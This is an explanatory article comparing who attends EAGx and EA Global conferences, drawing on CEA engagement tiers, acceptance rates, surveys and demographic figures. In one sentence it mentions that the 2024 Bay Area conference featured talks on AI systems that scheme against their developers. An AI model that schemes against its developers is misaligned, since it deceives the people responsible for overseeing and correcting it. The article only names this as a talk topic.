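Much less is known about how many attendees work on AI safety. In Cambridge, 30% of feedback survey respondents said that because of the conference they planned to work full-time for an EA organisation or in a primary cause area. This figure does not separate AI safety from other major causes or from other work at EA organisations. Respondents were also stating their intentions just after an exciting weekend, and the organisers advised caution in interpreting the result.

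Surveys of the wider movement also don't show which causes people work in. A reader of *A quick poll of 105 people at EAG on Friday evening*, a post about an EA Global conference, asked whether any larger survey does, since the EA Survey seemed to ask only which causes people think are most important. The answers could differ widely, because there are many more people who think AI safety is important than jobs in it, and a student who has just decided that it matters most may be years away from working on it.

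## How EAGx attendees differ from EA Global attendees

CEA sorts the people who use its programmes into tiers by how involved they are in EA, and it puts EAGx attendees one tier below EA Global attendees. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) describes this model, which CEA built to track its growth. The first tier, "Exploring EA", is for people who are curious and try something out, perhaps only once. EAGx attendees are in "Actively Involved with EA", for people who engage repeatedly and are starting to think about how EA could affect their lives. EA Global attendees are in "Committing to Impact", for people who are starting to take substantial action because of EA, even if they haven't achieved much yet.

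| Event | Tier | People in 2024 | People in 2025 | Growth, from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Summits | Exploring EA | 409 | 1,095 | 168% |
| Virtual events | Exploring EA | 1,230 | 2,630 | 114% |
| EAGx and similar events | Actively Involved with EA | 2,866 | 3,238 | 13% |
| EA Global | Committing to Impact | 2,294 | 2,943 | 28% |

Each figure counts people rather than attendances, though someone who went to both an EAGx and an EA Global presumably appears in both rows. The EAGx row also includes the London EA Student Summit, which the Centre for Effective Altruism treated as an "EAGx-like" event.

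Li and colleagues report that EAGx attendance grew 20% from 2024 to 2025, but their own counts give 13%. Two online copies of the post have the same mismatch. Growth of 20% would require about 3,440 attendees in 2025 or about 2,700 in 2024. The error is probably in the percentage, because the post has similar errors nearby. For example, it reports 233% growth in the number of highly engaged members in one set of university groups, but the rise from 36 to 84 is 133%.

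The tiers are weak evidence that the two audiences differ, because CEA assigned them to events rather than to individual attendees. It put EA Global in the higher tier because the event's admissions bar roughly matches the kind of person that tier was meant to describe. Someone who gives away half their income but attends only EAGxBerlin could count as "Actively Involved". A student who attends EA Global and then loses interest counts as "Committing to Impact" for that year. CEA warns that the model "will be wrong at the individual level in many cases".

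CEA wrote after its 2022 conferences that EAGx attendees generally go on to attend EA Global, though it gave no figure. Some of the difference between the two audiences may therefore come from comparing the same people a year or two apart.

### Where EA Summits fit

EA Summits are for people at an earlier stage than EAGx or EA Global attendees. The Centre for Effective Altruism's events page, *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*, describes them as one-day introductions to EA where most attendees are new to the ideas. At a national summit in São Paulo in June 2024, 62% of about 220 attendees were new to EA itself.

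The Summits are small, with about 120 people each in 2025, but CEA ran nine that year, up from three. The *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* of Effective Ventures, the charity that has housed CEA, says that CEA launched both the Summits and the online EA Connect to reach newcomers and people at an early stage. If these events attract people who would otherwise have started with an EAGx, EAGx audiences could become more experienced without any change in admissions. But the events could also send more newcomers on to EAGx, and no published figures show which effect is larger.

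EAGx programmes can already be fairly advanced. An organiser of *EAGxNYC 2023* described a scale from 1, for a talk anyone could follow, to 10, for a talk useful only to a handful of specialists. The team aimed for around 7 and included easier talks only if they were especially useful, such as one on avoiding burnout. Complaints that talks were too general were about as common as complaints that they were too niche, so the level was probably about right for the people who came, though a complete newcomer might have struggled.

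### Getting into EA Global

One of the two main things CEA staff look at in an EA Global application is EA context, meaning how well the applicant understands the core ideas and has engaged with them. Staff care less about how long someone has been involved, though courses and reading groups help show understanding. Applicants can disagree with common views in EA as long as they explain why.

The other is professional potential. CEA wants people who can make progress in a career that fits EA principles, or help others do so. Applicants don't need a settled plan. A doctoral student in molecular biology who is torn between alternative proteins and biosecurity could get in by explaining the choice clearly. Someone who writes only that they plan to start an AI safety organisation, with no details or relevant experience, may not get in.

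CEA may also reject people from EA Global if they mainly want to learn or to meet like-minded people. This is probably the clearest difference in the stated criteria, since CEA says EAGx is for people who want to learn more about what to do with EA ideas. CEA describes the criteria as otherwise similar, and each EAGx team sets its own bar. *EAGxBerkeley* (ES, tzukitchan and TheMatAllen, 2022) invited students, people early in their careers and people with roughly 20 to 50 hours of engagement with EA to the 2022 Berkeley conference. It also called for people who could mentor newcomers, so 50 hours wasn't an upper limit.

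In 2024 CEA began giving less weight to EA context when EA Global applicants had significant work experience, because it wanted more mid- and late-career professionals. Its example is someone new to EA who has spent 15 years in non-profit governance and operations. As a result, some people at EA Global may be newer to EA than most people at an EAGx.

*My First EAG Experience* (Ochotnicka, 2026) describes a very similar case. Ochotnicka had been in the EA community for six months but had 17 years of experience in technical work and in managing events and programmes. Having also taken four courses and read a great deal, Ochotnicka might have been admitted under the old policy too.

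Money also affects who attends. The default EA Global ticket costs $500, though students and job seekers can request a free one. Most EAGx conferences have a free option. In 2024, 216 people cancelled their EA Global tickets because they couldn't afford to attend. EA Global attendees also often have to travel farther, because there are only three of these conferences a year. These costs probably make the EA Global audience somewhat richer and further along in their careers than admissions decisions alone would.

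Neither series now admits anyone under 18, because of CEA's insurance, though children attended some earlier EAGx conferences with a chaperone.

### Acceptance rates

| Conference | Applications | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| EA Global 2022 | 5,988 | 76% |
| EA Global 2023 | 4,036 | 76% |
| EA Global 2024 | 3,460 | 84% |
| *EAGxBerkeley 2022* | 900 | 67% (registered) |
| *EAGxNYC 2023* | about 655 | about 82% |
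| *Report and data for EAGxAustralia 2023* | 361 | 88% |

On these figures, EA Global in 2024 looks slightly easier to get into than EAGxNYC and much easier than EAGxBerkeley. But the Berkeley figure is probably too low because it counts registrations. The New York figure leaves out the 75 people the team invited directly, and counting them as accepted applicants would raise it to about 84%, the same as EA Global's.

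Even perfectly accurate acceptance rates wouldn't show which conference has lower admission standards, because different people apply to each. Suppose that each conference gets 100 applicants. Of the EA Global applicants, 84 have serious career plans and 16 do not, and a strict team accepts the 84. Of the EAGx applicants, 70 know the basic ideas and 30 have barely heard of EA, and a lenient team accepts the 70. EA Global would then have the higher acceptance rate even though its standards are stricter.

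CEA says that EA Global's current admissions bar has been roughly in place since 2023, which implies that the bar was different in 2022, yet the acceptance rate was 76% in both years. The rate then rose by eight points in 2024. CEA suspects that the new policy on experienced professionals contributed to the rise, but applications also fell by 14%, and the number approved fell from about 3,070 to about 2,920.

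CEA thinks many people who would clearly get into EA Global don't apply, partly because they believe it is very selective. Several readers were surprised that EA Global had accepted 84% of applicants.

EAGx has accepted a larger share of undergraduate applicants than EA Global. In a May 2025 addition to *Uni Groups Team's Quick takes*, the CEA Groups Team (2024) reported that EA Global had accepted about three-quarters of undergraduate applicants in 2024 and about half of first-time undergraduate applicants to the 2025 Bay Area conference. Ollie Base replied that EAGx had accepted about 82% of undergraduate applicants and about 76% of first-time undergraduate applicants across 2024 and 2025.

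EA Global turned away about half of first-time undergraduates, and EAGx about a quarter. This is the best evidence that EAGx is easier for newcomers to get into, though it compares one EA Global with two years of EAGx conferences, and Base said he hadn't checked the data closely. Undergraduates who apply to EA Global are probably keener on average than those who apply to an EAGx. If so, the difference in admission standards is larger than the rejection rates suggest.

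The EAGx acceptance rates also imply that at most three-quarters of undergraduate applicants were first-timers. This upper limit follows from the overall rate of 82% if the EAGx teams accepted every undergraduate who had been before. If they rejected some of the returning students, the share of first-timers was lower.

### Who comes to EA Global

CEA reports much more about EA Global's attendance and ratings than about who attends. EA Global's review of its 2025 London conference reports 1,596 attendees, the most up to then, and a record score for how likely people were to recommend it. It doesn't give shares for first-timers, students, career stages or causes, although 523 people answered the survey. At least 54% of the people who attended an EA Global that year went to the London conference, so a survey of that conference alone would have covered most of the audience.

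There is only scattered evidence of attendees' interests. Eight people from the research group MIT FutureTech (2026) attended the London conference in May 2026, where they met staff from the World Bank, Rethink Priorities, the AI research organisation Epoch and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The group reported a lot of excitement about its work among people in AI economics, safety and governance. But people who seek out a group because of its AI research are not representative of all attendees.

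In London the year before, more than 400 people listened to a discussion of EA's relationship to AI safety. But it was the closing session, so many would have come whatever the subject.

A conference's theme sometimes determines much of its audience. The 2024 Bay Area conference was about global catastrophic risks, and EA Global's review highlights talks on engineered pandemics and on AI systems that scheme against their developers. The causes its attendees prioritised would have been a poor guide to EA Global in general. CEA doesn't favour any cause in admissions and has no target for the number of attendees from each.

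One would still expect EA Global attendees to prioritize AI safety more than EAGx attendees do, because Rethink Priorities found that people who are more engaged with EA give AI risks a higher priority. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have asked both audiences the same question about causes. CEA has also set up a team to run AI events for experienced people, some of whom may now go to those instead of EA Global.

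### Asking both audiences the same questions

The 2024 EA Survey compares engagement more directly, because it asked the same people about both series. Among highly engaged respondents, 34% had made a valuable new connection through EA Global in the past year and 30% through EAGx. Among less engaged respondents, the shares were 1.7% and 5.2%. These figures and the overall averages imply that about 57% of respondents were highly engaged, so less engaged people made up about 12% of those who credited EAGx with a new connection and about 4% of those who credited EA Global.

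This supports CEA's ranking of the two audiences but also suggests that most people who benefit from an EAGx are already heavily involved in EA. The survey covers only attendees who made a connection, and newcomers may find it harder to make one. The comparison is also partly circular, because the survey gives attending an EA Global as an example of "considerable engagement".

In the survey, respondents who had joined EA recently were less likely than long-standing members to have made a connection through EA Global, but there was no such difference for EAGx.

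The evidence on age is older and doesn't fit the usual picture. SEADS, a group of Swiss data scientists, compared the post-event surveys from three conferences:

| Conference | Average age | Women |
|---|---|---|
| EA Global London 2019 | 27.4 | 28% |
| EA Global Virtual 2020 | 27.5 | 39% |
| EAGx Virtual 2020 | 29.1 | 30% |

The EAGx respondents were the oldest, by more than a year and a half. With about 350 responses from the EAGx and about 120 from the virtual EA Global, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. But an online conference in the first months of the pandemic may have attracted people who would never have travelled to an in-person one. Respondents at the 2022 Berkeley EAGx averaged 25.6 years old, younger than those at either EA Global, though the conferences were in different years and on different continents.

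SEADS also compared new and returning attendees at the virtual EA Global and found no significant difference in age or gender. The sample was small, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a newer audience is younger. White attendees were significantly more likely than others to have been to a conference before.

Something similar may have happened in 2022, when EA Global held three conferences of about 1,300 to 1,500 people each, according to *EA Global in 2022 and plans for 2023* by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). People of colour made up 38% of applicants but 33% of registered attendees. CEA's best guess was that applicants of colour were newer to EA on average, which would have made them less likely to be admitted.

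Women and non-binary people made up 33% of registered attendees at those EA Global conferences. At EAGxBoston the same year, about 45% of attendees were women, according to their application forms. This comparison is fairer than most because neither figure depends on who answered a feedback survey. But many people at EA Global did not give their gender, and Boston was only one of that year's EAGx conferences.
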